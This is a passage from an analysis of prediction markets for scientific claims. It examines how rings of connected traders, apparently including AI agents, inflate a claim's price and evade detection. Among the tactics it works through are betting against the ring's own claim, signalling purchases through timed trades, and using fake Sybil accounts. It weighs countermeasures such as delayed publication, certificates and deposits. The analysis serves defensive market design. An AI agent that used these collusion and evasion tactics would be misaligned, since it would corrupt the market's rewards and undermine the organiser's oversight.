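If a ring moves the price from 0.3 to 0.8 by buying 223 contracts at b = 100, removing those contracts returns the price to 0.3, and the author gains nothing from the purchases. No market is known to have paid authors this way.

The calculation fails if outsiders have already traded against the ring. Suppose a sceptic has bought 223 "not confirmed" contracts and brought the price back to 0.3. Removing the ring's purchases but keeping hers gives an adjusted price of about 0.04. She traded only because the ring had inflated the price, so the formula corrects an error that her trade had already corrected.

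The adjusted price can also be wrong when connected traders are right. If they know that a claim should trade at 80 cents and buy first, outsiders who agree have no reason to buy. The adjusted price then falls to 30 cents, and the author loses a deserved reward.

A ring could exploit the double correction by betting against its own claim. If members buy 223 "not confirmed" contracts, the price drops from 30 to about 4 cents, and outsiders who see that the claim is underpriced buy it back up to 30. Removing the ring's bets then gives an adjusted price of 80 cents. With one claim in ten settled, this costs the ring 3.6 credits on average, less than the 5.8 it would pay for an ordinary push. The organiser could prevent this by removing connected traders' positions only when they favour the claim.

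Changing the order of trading would avoid all three problems. Outsiders could trade first, and the organiser could record the price at that point to set the author's reward. Connected traders could then enter and improve the final forecast. An undeclared partner would still count as an outsider and could therefore push up the price that sets the reward.

### Hidden trade histories

If the market hides who bought what, a ring member can falsely claim to have returned a favour. If partners notice only one missing favour in ten, the earlier formula implies that the ring can last only if members weight the next round by at least 0.93, instead of 0.58.

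Ring members can prove their purchases to each other even if the public record leaves out names. A member could promise to buy 45 contracts at exactly noon, and the partner would see the price jump from 30 to 40 cents. To prevent this, the organiser would have to collect trades and publish only their combined effect, perhaps once a day. Even then, a small ring whose claims attract few other buyers could learn a lot from the daily price.

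Members could also show each other their account pages. Some electronic voting schemes let voters secretly replace a vote, so an earlier receipt doesn't prove their final choice. A market would need something similar, but a trader's balance after contracts settle would still give evidence of what the trader held. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that scientific data markets use zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a fact about private data without revealing the data. If the market's records supported such proofs, a ring member could more easily prove to a partner that it had bought the promised contracts.

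Secrecy would mean that only the organiser could run the detection test described earlier, because the test requires data on whose claims each trader buys. Outsiders could no longer discount purchases by an author's friends, or check whether the organiser was ignoring a favoured group. A leak like the one at ICLR could also end the secrecy all at once.

Publishing the names late is a compromise. Suppose a member who stops giving support can go on receiving it for T rounds before the others find out. Honouring the bargain pays only if:

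δ ≥ (c/v)^(1/T)

With a cost of 5.8 credits and a benefit of 10, a ten-round delay raises the required weight from 0.58 to 0.95. The organiser and its auditors would still see every trade immediately, and the public could check their work later. The delay works only if members can't verify purchases sooner by other means.

### Who controls an agent

Every rule here except hiding trades has to treat accounts under the same control as one trader. Otherwise, an author banned from buying its own claims can open a second account and use it to buy them. Under the cluster-based rule, a new account with no known ties counts as an independent supporter, so the adjusted price still includes its purchases.

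A ring can also defeat the lottery with fake accounts (Sybil identities). If a market draws ten of its 1,000 agents to trade on each claim, a ring's five partners would fill 0.05 of those places on average. If the ring added 1,000 fake accounts, it would fill about five, enough to push the price to 80 cents within the position limit. Buterin's rule has a similar weakness because it limits each pair separately. Ten accounts form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so doubling the accounts raises the ceiling on the ring's match from 90 to 380 credits when M = 1.

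A persistent identity would let an organiser follow an agent across rounds and penalise its owner. Tomašev and colleagues propose credentials that software can verify, and would require agents and institutions that work with sensitive data to hold certificates. A claims market could require certificates too, and apply one position limit to everything an institution runs. But a certificate may not name whoever controls the agent. One company may own an agent while another writes its prompts, and a contractor could run seemingly independent agents for several clients.

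Refundable deposits make fake accounts more expensive, though perhaps not by enough to deter a ring. The forfeit calculated earlier for a fairly accurate test was 49 credits. With deposits of that size, 1,000 accounts would tie up 49,000 credits. If those credits could earn 1% a month elsewhere, the accounts would cost 490 credits a month. A ring that netted 4.2 credits per inflated claim would cover this with 117 claims, which six authors could publish in twenty rounds.

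The threat of losing the deposits matters much more, but only if the organiser can link the accounts. The ring loses 49 credits if the organiser discovers one account and can't trace the others, but 49,000 if it can trace them all. A non-refundable entry fee would work without tracing, but every small laboratory that wanted to trade on a few claims would also have to pay it.
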